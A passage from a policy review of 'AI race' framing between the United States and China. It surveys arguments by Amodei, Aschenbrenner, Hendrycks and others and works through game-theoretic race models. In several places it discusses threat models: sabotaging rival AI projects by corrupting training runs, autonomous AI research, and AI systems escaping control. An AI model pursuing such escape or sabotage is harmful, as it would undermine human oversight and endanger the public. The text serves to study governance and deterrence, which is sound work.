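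Amodei also addresses competition among American companies, which talk of a national lead can hide. Suppose the United States is two years ahead of China, but its leading company is only two months ahead of the next American one. The leading company cannot safely pause for six months unless its competitors pause too. Amodei therefore wants a common legal framework for companies in the democracies. He admits that American policymakers have largely rejected both the chip controls and the regulation he has proposed.

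A country with a large lead could also set terms for others. Amodei called this strategy an "entente" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries until it had a clear lead, even if temporary. It would use that lead to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to keep competing. Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and against America's own security interests. Current Affairs criticizes Amodei for relying, in its view, on a simple division between good democracies and bad autocracies.

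Aschenbrenner would also offer China a deal, but only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would agree to safety rules and to limits on the spread of dangerous AI. In return, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. He thinks an earlier treaty would probably fail because cheating would be too tempting. The nuclear treaties of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building some more would have gained either side little. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could win the race with a secret project.

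China would have the strongest reason to attack just when it realised it was losing. Aschenbrenner recognises this and hopes that an attractive offer would prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But rivals can take longer to reach an agreement than a two-year lead in AI would allow. Zelikow and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union needed eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, and did so only after the worst of their confrontation had passed.

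For a lead to make AI safer, then, several things have to be true:

- The lead is longer than the delay that safety requires, and the leader can measure both well enough to know this.
- All the important developers on the leading side slow down together.
- The rival cannot steal the leader's systems, and does not attack them.
- The leading government chooses to spend its advantage on safety, and does not use it to dominate its rivals or its own citizens.

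Amodei takes the last of these seriously. He would ban democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and he worries that a handful of people could one day command an army of drones without needing anyone else's cooperation.

Of the three arguments, this one comes closest to needing race framing, because a government won't fund a lead unless it believes that being ahead matters. The argument also requires that government to stop racing when a month of progress is worth more than ever. A government that sees its lead as insurance against accidents may be willing to use it for safety work. One that has told voters for years that coming second means ruin will find this harder, because every month spent on safety will look like a month given to China.

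### Faster progress and fewer misunderstandings

The three arguments so far treat speed as a downside of staying ahead. But Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks speed could help prevent war by shortening the uncertain period before AGI. Her example is the early nuclear age. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

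Kreps expects AGI to reduce this kind of uncertainty. Leaders considering a blockade, for example, could use it to model how the blockade would affect the other country's politics and whether it might lead to war. Governments and companies would build their own systems but agree on common ways to test and compare forecasts. Rivals might still want different things, but each would have a better idea of the other's likely reaction.

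Reaching AGI sooner could lower the total risk of war by shortening the uncertain period, but only if hurrying doesn't raise the yearly risk too much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year of that period carries a 2 per cent chance that a misunderstanding starts a major war. Over 20 years the total risk is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. If AGI arrives in 10 years and ends the uncertainty, the total risk is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. But if hurrying raises the yearly risk to 4 per cent, the total over those 10 years is about 34 per cent. Halving the dangerous period therefore stops helping once the yearly risk roughly doubles. This calculation also leaves out any extra chance of losing control of the AGI itself.

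Kreps assumes that governments can see roughly what their rivals are doing, for instance through published test results or estimates of each project's computing power. She admits that revealing more than a rival may put a country at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. Her assumption partly conflicts with Aschenbrenner's view, because a government that believed a few months' lead would be decisive would probably hide what its models can do as well as their weights.

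Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which leaves a long period of uncertainty that going faster could shorten. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be only one or two years away. If he is right, going faster would remove little of the uncertainty that worries Kreps and would take away some of the time his plan depends on.

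## Views that accept the security concern but reject the race

Some people who see advanced AI as a national security problem still think it would be a mistake for any country to race to build it. The most widely discussed proposal of this kind is to make the race impossible for any country to win.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company with an American defence contract. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers hold back from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. MAIM is supposed to work like this:

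1. A state starts a project that could give it sole control of superintelligence.
2. Its rivals find out and see a threat to their survival, whether or not the state can control the system.
3. The rivals cannot rely on promises of good behaviour, so they threaten to sabotage the project. They start with covert operations, such as corrupting a training run, and can escalate to destroying data centres.
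4. The first state expects this, so it gives up its bid for dominance or negotiates limits that also bind its rivals.

The proposal's main attraction is that it doesn't require trust or goodwill, because even a government that cared nothing about safety would hold back if it expected rivals to sabotage its project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that sabotage is feasible today because the largest data centres are hard to bury, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chains for AI chips are fragile. They propose that states treat fully autonomous AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion, as a red line. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

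For MAIM to work as a deterrent, states would have to leave their AI projects somewhat visible and vulnerable, which conflicts with the defenders' case for locking down model weights. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose raising laboratories to the highest of RAND's five security levels, so that rivals can monitor them and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But a laboratory that Chinese spies can enter may also be open to other thieves, and Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

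### Would the threat work?

Sabotage might fail. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a state could rebuild its data centres, move them underground or spread training over many sites. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project would take a lot of time and money, which would slow the project down.

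Even reliable sabotage might not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well carry on and hope. Let q be the chance that sabotage succeeds, W the value of winning, and C any cost of being sabotaged beyond the loss of the project. If stopping is worth 0, then racing is worth

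(1 − q)W − qC.

The threat of sabotage deters a state from racing only if C is greater than W(1 − q)/q, where W is the value of winning, q is the chance that sabotage succeeds, and C is the harm the state suffers from successful sabotage beyond losing the project. If q is 90 per cent, C has to exceed a ninth of W. If C is zero, the threat doesn't deter unless sabotage is certain to work. So the threat has to include something worse than losing the project, such as a wider war. But that would also hurt the state making the threat, which makes the threat harder to believe.

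Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that races anyway. Such a state would have to divert resources to defence, might choose less provocative research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These effects could slow a race, but they are weaker than the deterrence MAIM is meant to provide.

Rivals could also misread each other. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney ask which of these steps would justify an attack, and note that a state could advance gradually without giving its rival a clear reason to act. Rehman and his co-authors fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack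 would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. The comparison is limited, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a laboratory could hand over its research to AI gradually and in secret.

Finally, sabotage could lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore prefer to risk American dominance rather than attempt sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, since a frightened state might attack with or without a doctrine. They want inspections and agreed steps of escalation to make attacks based on a mistake less likely. Mazarr thinks they draw the wrong lesson from the Cold War. He argues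 that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first.

Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the claim that they should. For the prediction, he puts the chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at 70 per cent. If so, he puts the chance that it will resort to serious sabotage at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States will then back down at 60 per cent. Multiplying these gives

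0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

or about a one in four chance that this dynamic slows AI development by at least six months. These are one analyst's judgements, and a small change in each would move the result a lot. Whether MAIM is desirable depends on other things, including how bad a nuclear war would be and how much a slowdown would help researchers solve alignment.

MAIM also relies on the most dangerous belief behind race framing, that sole control of superintelligence would be decisive. An official who accepts this belief from MAIM but doubts that sabotage would work has a strong reason to race. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this outcome a "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's success more.

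### Surviving the transition instead of winning it

Mazarr proposes a strategy that does not involve threatening sabotage. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much stronger in some fields than in others, so he thinks no single moment will give one country control. Under his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would monitor China's progress, avoid falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for accidents, terrorism and AI systems that escape control. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to be able to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, regardless of who is ahead or how fast it arrives.

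This strategy is useful against many dangers and requires little cooperation from Beijing. Its main weakness is that it assumes gradual progress. If AI research suddenly accelerated, a country might have little time to adapt. The strategy could also recreate the security dilemma, because China could see Mazarr's plan to disperse and harden data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance.

Other analysts still describe AI as a competition, but one with no final winner. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a marathon to spread useful AI through the economy rather than a sprint to AGI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, proposes judging countries by the benefits they gain from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this measure, a safety test that prevents a serious accident improves a country's position. Measuring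 the effect of race framing requires a comparison case in which countries remain rivals but nobody expects a final victory, and these proposals come close to describing one.

LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, coming first in the race will not be decisive, and that if AGI threatens deterrence, other nuclear powers will take great risks to preserve it.

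### Treating the technology as the threat

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offer the clearest plan for guarding against advanced AI itself, whoever builds it. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. The two countries would check each other's compliance because neither trusts the other.

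Such an agreement might still need to be backed by force. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* cites a 2023 *TIME* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that countries that signed a moratorium should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. The attack might look the same as one under MAIM, but it would be meant to enforce a ban on building the system that also applied to the attackers.

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, make the less drastic proposal that the United States keep competing with China while cooperating with it to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. They think China will eventually have very powerful AI whatever the United States does. Export controls only delay this, and each tenfold increase in computing power improves performance by much less than tenfold, so America's advantage in chips won't keep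 China behind forever.

Brundage and Werner also argue that if American leaders present AI as a way to overturn Communist Party rule, Beijing may cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan or combine its companies into one national project. In their view, Beijing will have more room for caution if American leaders reassure it that they have no such aim. Only evidence about Chinese leaders can test these predictions. Beijing may also find such reassurance hard to believe. Delaney doubts that the United States could bind itself in advance, because a country with a decisive advantage would no longer face the pressures that make states keep their promises.

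At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, so the two governments are now trying a version of this approach. There is still no consensus on the talks' goals. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who wants an agreement that constrains China's AI and places modest limits on America's. The paper objects that this would turn the talks into an arms control negotiation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends modest goals under the label "AI safety in parallel". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the wider contest over chips, talent and military AI exposes the talks to suspicion about each side's intentions.

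### Can a security frame stay separate from rivalry?

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht doubts that governments should treat AI as a security matter at all. Writing just after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, he found few signs that the American government was taking over AI. When Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits. Yet many people in AI policy already treated a government takeover as certain. Leicht thinks such predictions can be self-fulfilling, because organisations that expect security agencies to take charge rewrite their proposals to suit those agencies.

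He notes that several groups gain from this. Leading laboratories could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, and defence companies could win long contracts. Safety advocates might find Republicans more willing to make a military technology reliable than to regulate a commercial one. The predictions may still be right, but these motives are a reason to check them.

Leicht's strongest objection is to secrecy. Once officials classify what AI systems can do, they can dismiss outside experts as uninformed and tell legislators that the subject is too sensitive to debate. He also fears that military competition would make laboratories cut more corners than commercial competition does, and that the change would be hard to reverse. He would leave AI mainly to companies and civilian regulators for longer. But that gives up some protection against theft that security agencies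 could provide, and it relies on civilian regulation that Washington has been reluctant to adopt.

There is some evidence that a security frame can protect safety work even in a government that wants to win a race. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* reports that the Trump administration dropped bias, privacy and misinformation from the government's work on AI standards and narrowed it to cybersecurity and alignment, where officials recognised that a catastrophe could harm national security. For catastrophic risk, this favours the security frame. But it also shows how the frame can depend on rivalry, since the same officials judged what mattered by whether it affected the race.

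A government's response when its scientists find a better way to control AI is a practical test of whether it sees the technology or China as the main threat. If it mainly fears the technology, it should want China to have the method too, as the United States wanted the Soviet Union to have safer locks on its nuclear weapons. A government more worried about China will be tempted to keep the method secret, especially if it also makes AI more useful. Many safety methods improve both control and usefulness, so the temptation to compete is strong. Governments could resist it by treating only particular hazards as security matters, such as the release of models that help people make pathogens, instead of all AI progress. They could also put civilians in charge and commit in advance to sharing certain safety results.

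### If companies would race anyway

A more sceptical position is that race framing makes almost no difference, because commercial competition already determines how fast AI develops. Leicht does not hold this view, but his description of the industry supports it. AI companies can sell each improvement to their models, investors pay for the next one, and competition among American laboratories keeps them all working on further improvements.

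Suppose a laboratory wants to release a model within six weeks to beat a competitor, and fear of China alone would make it release within six months. The sceptics would be right in this case, because the laboratory would release in six weeks with or without the fear of China. But suppose legislators are also considering a law that requires twelve weeks of testing. If talk of a race with China defeats the law, the framing has shortened testing by six weeks without changing the laboratory's own plans.

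Proof that commercial competition is fierce would therefore not confirm the sceptical position. It would need evidence such as the following:

- Laboratories shorten their tests when a competitor is about to release a model, but not when officials talk more about China.
- Legislators are as likely to support a safety rule when its opponents mention China as when they mention only costs and innovation.
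- Governments that face similar lobbying but don't describe AI as a race adopt equally weak rules.

The position also has to account for governments' own actions. In a mathematical model from RAND, states decide whether to speed up AGI development by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. If states do decide this way, framing can affect their decisions by changing those perceptions. The sceptic would have to show that officials base their perceptions on other sources, such as intelligence reports and test results.

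The table sorts the positions by their answers to two questions.

| Position | Does the framing itself change behaviour? | Is government security involvement good for safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Critics of racing (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | Yes, it adds haste and mistrust | Doubtful if the government's aim is to win |
| Defenders of competition (Aschenbrenner, Amodei) | Little, because the rivalry is real anyway | Yes, especially against theft |
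| Deterrence (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Partly: clear threats and red lines can restrain rivals | Yes, it makes the threat of sabotage possible |
| Resilience (Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller) | Yes, belief in a sudden victory could provoke an attack | Yes, if it focuses on defence and recovery |
| Technology as the threat (Brundage and Werner, Scher and colleagues) | Yes, according to Brundage and Werner | Yes, if rivals can cooperate and check compliance |
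| Civilian control (Leicht) | Yes, predictions of securitisation help bring it about | Mostly no |
| Framing is inert | No, companies would race for money | Could be either |

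## What models of arms races show

Critics and defenders of race framing disagree about how competitors trade safety for speed, a choice that game theorists have modelled. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report that a journal published in 2016. Its enmity variable measures how much worse a team thinks a rival's success would be than its own. If race framing raises enmity, the model predicts how much safety competitors would sacrifice as a result.

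### The basic model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

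A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, while skill can differ between teams by up to ten points. If µ is 0.5, dropping every precaution still gains one point, which is more than the largest possible difference in skill.

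Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice. They start with the case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Suppose every team chooses the same safety s, and one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

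1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to a rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The expected gain from cutting safety is therefore εes/µ.
3. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium, the gain equals the cost.

This gives es/µ = 1/n, or

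s = µ/(en).

The formula applies when µ is less than en. Otherwise, all teams choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability x, its safety is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they are unlikely to win otherwise. When µ is less than en − e + 1, the overall risk of disaster is

1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)].

If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, again up to a maximum of 1. When µ is at least e, the risk averaged over all possible leads is

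1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)µ^n].

The table gives the probability of disaster from these formulas when µ is 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Their own capability | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

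Halving enmity makes disaster less likely in every row, which supports the critics, but the size of the effect varies a lot. With two teams, it eliminates the risk if neither team knows anything, and lowers it by only 11 percentage points if each team knows its own capability. The effect also depends on µ. If µ were 2 instead of 1, two teams that knew nothing would choose complete safety even at maximum enmity, because cutting corners would gain them too little.

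The defenders can reply that the number of teams matters too, and that merging companies into national projects could make up for greater hostility. In the no-information case, safety depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 towards each other would choose the same level of safety, 0.5, as two national projects with an enmity of 1.

Adding teams can lower the risk. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

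### Lead divided by enmity

The public-information result is the most useful one for judging race framing, because it includes both the hostility that worries critics and the lead that defenders want. Let Δ be the leader's lead and s its safety. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower is indifferent when

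s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e.

This is the safest the leader can be without giving the follower a reason to gamble on overtaking it.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. If race framing raises enmity to 0.9, safety falls to 0.33 and the risk of disaster rises from 40 to 67 per cent. Critics of race framing can cite this result, but its defenders can use the same formula to argue for chip controls and faster development, because the leader could return to a safety of 0.6 by increasing its lead to 0.54. In this model, race framing makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

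Race framing could lower the risk if it persuaded the government to stop theft. Suppose that without race framing, enmity is 0.5 and spies reduce the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, so the leader's safety is 0.2. If race framing raises enmity to 0.9 but the government stops the theft, the lead stays at 0.3 and safety is 0.33. The same security without the added enmity would raise safety further, to 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the follower's. If the United States leads and race framing makes only Americans more hostile, safety in the formula does not change. It falls if American talk makes Chinese officials more afraid of an American victory, which is one way critics say the framing raises risk. Critics also say it raises risk through its effect on Americans. Modeling that effect requires a different version, in which the leader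 cannot be sure of winning, because a team's own enmity then affects how much safety it gives up.

### Luck, information and hype

In the basic model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck through a variable m, which they call decisiveness. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

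e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and not enmity. A state that is 0.3 ahead wins 57 per cent of the time when m is 1, and 95 per cent of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety is again its lead divided by enmity.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety has a bigger effect on who wins. Greater enmity never makes states safer, whatever they know about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that enmity might be high because the states are already bitter rivals, or because the technology may be so powerful that losing would be a serious threat. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. But even bitter rivals are unlikely to sacrifice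 much safety to finish a fighter jet first.

Race framing could raise enmity in both ways, and it could also raise officials' estimates of decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that believing hype about rapid and certain progress can add risk if the hype is wrong. A government that thinks a month's delay will decide the race has a stronger reason to skip a month of tests than one that thinks the outcome depends mostly on luck.

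Luck also changes the effect of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capabilities often makes a race more dangerous. In the later model, public information about capabilities leads states that are far apart to compete less, but it leads states that are close to cut corners to get ahead. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and less dangerous when m is below that. Race framing that leads governments to hide their AI capabilities could therefore raise or lower the risk in this model.

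The missile race of the 1950s shows how private information can be dangerous, because a false belief about being behind can speed up a race. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of them by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to their 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The example is weaker evidence about safety, since building more missiles is not the same as testing them less.

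Both versions so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's safety matters, as it would if both states tested dangerous systems while racing. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because some of the benefit of its care goes to its rival. Take two states that know nothing about capabilities, with µ and enmity both at 1 and no luck. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, both states lower their safety from 0.5 to 0.25.

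A race is also more dangerous when one rival cares less about disasters. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may care less, and find that a democracy facing such a rival cuts back on safety in response. This supports defenders of the race framing who say a Chinese victory would be dangerous, but it also implies that racing against China would make the United States less careful.

### When a lead makes the follower reckless

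*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that a lead can make a race more dangerous, whereas in the basic public-information model a larger lead always allows more safety. In the paper's model, two states gradually learn how to use a technology. In each period, a state can deploy a version of the technology or wait to learn more. More capable versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk.

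The effect of enmity can be sudden in this model. Suppose two states are tied and would each have an even chance of winning safely if both waited. Losing costs e, and a disaster costs 1. If one state deploys early, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning at once, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a 50 per cent chance that nothing happens and both go back to waiting. These numbers are invented, but the payoffs follow the paper's. Waiting is worth −0.5e and deploying early is worth −0.1 − 0.25e, so early deployment is better when

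0.25e > 0.1, that is, when e > 0.4.

Race framing that raised enmity from 0.1 to 0.3 would have no effect here, but a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 would make a cautious state gamble. Finding no effect from a small increase in hostility therefore wouldn't rule out danger from a larger one.

A lead can be dangerous because the follower may still win by deploying the technology it already has. A hostile follower whose technology has a decent chance of working may take that risk instead of waiting to learn more. The leader may then rush as well, partly to finish the race before the follower causes a disaster. If the follower catches up, both may become more careful, because each has a fair chance of winning with a safer version. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a simplified race.

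This result weakens the case for using a lead to slow down. A lead still helps against a less hostile or much weaker rival, but a moderate lead over a hostile and capable one can be worse than no lead. Race framing would create the most dangerous combination if it made China more hostile while leaving it close behind.

Safety research can also increase the total risk of disaster. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, neither state uses its most capable version if doing so carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster, but both always use it if safety research lowers that chance below about 17 per cent. Such an increase is less likely when enmity is high, because hostile states would have used the dangerous version anyway.

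Sharing knowledge may give a follower a reason not to gamble. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. But when the rewards of being first are high, the deal prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals falls within a certain range.

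### When restraint is possible

In the models so far, competitors are already racing, and the question is how much safety they give up. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models whether they would race at all. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by giving less priority to safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both payoffs by c. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of getting AGI first. If only one accelerates, the other gets it first with probability x, which is less than one half.

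Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

Race framing can move the countries from one game to the other by changing how officials value second place. In another invented example, A = 10, x = 0.25 and c = 1.5. If officials think second place is worth 6, accelerating gains 0.25 × (10 − 6) = 1, which is less than the added danger of 1.5. If they come to think it is worth only 2, accelerating gains 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2, and mutual restraint is no longer stable, even though the technology hasn't changed. But if second place really is worth only 2, the officials have corrected a mistake, and the defenders are right that the framing merely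 describes the situation.

Even in the coordination game, with second place worth 6, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above 1/1.5, or about 67 per cent. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the threshold is 11 per cent. The RAND threshold is higher partly because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country adds no danger by joining a race that has already begun. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. If a second accelerating country raised c by more than 1 for both, holding back would be better even against a rival that was certain to race.

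Abraham and colleagues also model countries that choose their pace repeatedly and earn returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Even if AGI alone would create a prisoner's dilemma, careful development can then be stable, provided that it earns more than accelerated development in the meantime. In the example where accelerating brings a gain of 2 and a loss of 1.5, careful development has to earn about 0.06 more per round if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given round, and 0.5 more if that chance is 50 per cent. Believing that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder, even if nobody becomes more hostile.

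In a later RAND model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the rivals can also damage each other's projects. Root finds that the United States and China would both choose sabotage if they played the game only once, although both economies would grow most if they cooperated.

### Trust and watching the rival

Two 2026 models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh describe races that unfold over time, in which competitors can respond to each other's restraint. The competitors are companies, but Fudenberg and Koh say their results may also apply to the United States and China.

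*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that develop AI until each decides to stop for good. Further development raises a company's profits but may cause a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Suppose another month of work would permanently raise a company's profits by 3 per cent while its rival made no progress. The company should continue if the chance of disaster that month is 2 per cent, but stop if it is 4 per cent. If the rival keeps developing, however, stopping leaves the company behind without removing the danger.

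In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rational companies will stop by the time the danger outweighs the gain, if each knows the other is rational and can see at once when it stops. Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, and make each slower to notice when the rival has stopped. They study a case in which each company would prefer to stop immediately if the other did. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both companies are willing to stop. With more trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

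In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, two sides that are willing to stop can end up racing because they distrust each other. Telling Americans that China will race regardless lowers their trust that China would stop. If the claim is false, this could be disastrous even if neither side becomes more hostile.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can slow down, pause and restart AI development. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading company's AI gets ahead of it. Suppose profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both companies raced, but safety research can only keep up with half the racing speed. Racing then adds about 10 percentage points of growth a year. If it also adds a yearly risk of disaster above about 10 per cent, both companies would earn more by keeping to the speed of safety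 research.

Two companies may race even if both want mutual restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that, among the kinds of equilibrium they compare, only racing is possible when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are possible when it is moderate, and only restraint is possible when it is high. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but both companies may still race at some levels of risk.

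The model partly supports the idea that a leader would use its lead for safety. When restraint is an equilibrium, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. It pauses out of self-interest, without a treaty or any concern for the public. But a leader that sees little risk will keep racing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A company that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break a period of mutual restraint. The finding that information can make a race more dangerous comes from a model in which competitors decide only once, where learning about a rival may reveal that the contest is close. When competitors can respond over time, information also lets them see and return each other's restraint. In *Racing to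 Ruin*, however, faster detection sometimes has a drawback, because each company may wait for proof that the other has stopped before it stops itself.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have no regulator, and adding one to the basic model shows why national rules can be difficult. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.9, the leader's safety is 0.33 without regulation. If its government requires a safety of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing a safety just below 0.3, and it prefers this to letting the leader win. The rule therefore makes the leader lose the race and raises the risk of disaster slightly, from 67 to 70 per cent. If the same rule bound both countries, the leader would win with a safety of 0.6. This supports both the defenders' fear of regulating alone and the critics' wish for cooperation.

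The Anh Han and co-authors examine how rewards and punishments could change behaviour in a broad class of technology races. They also warn that believing in an AI race may lead people to cut corners, whether or not there is one. Most other models assume a race exists, so they cannot show whether talk of a race would start one.

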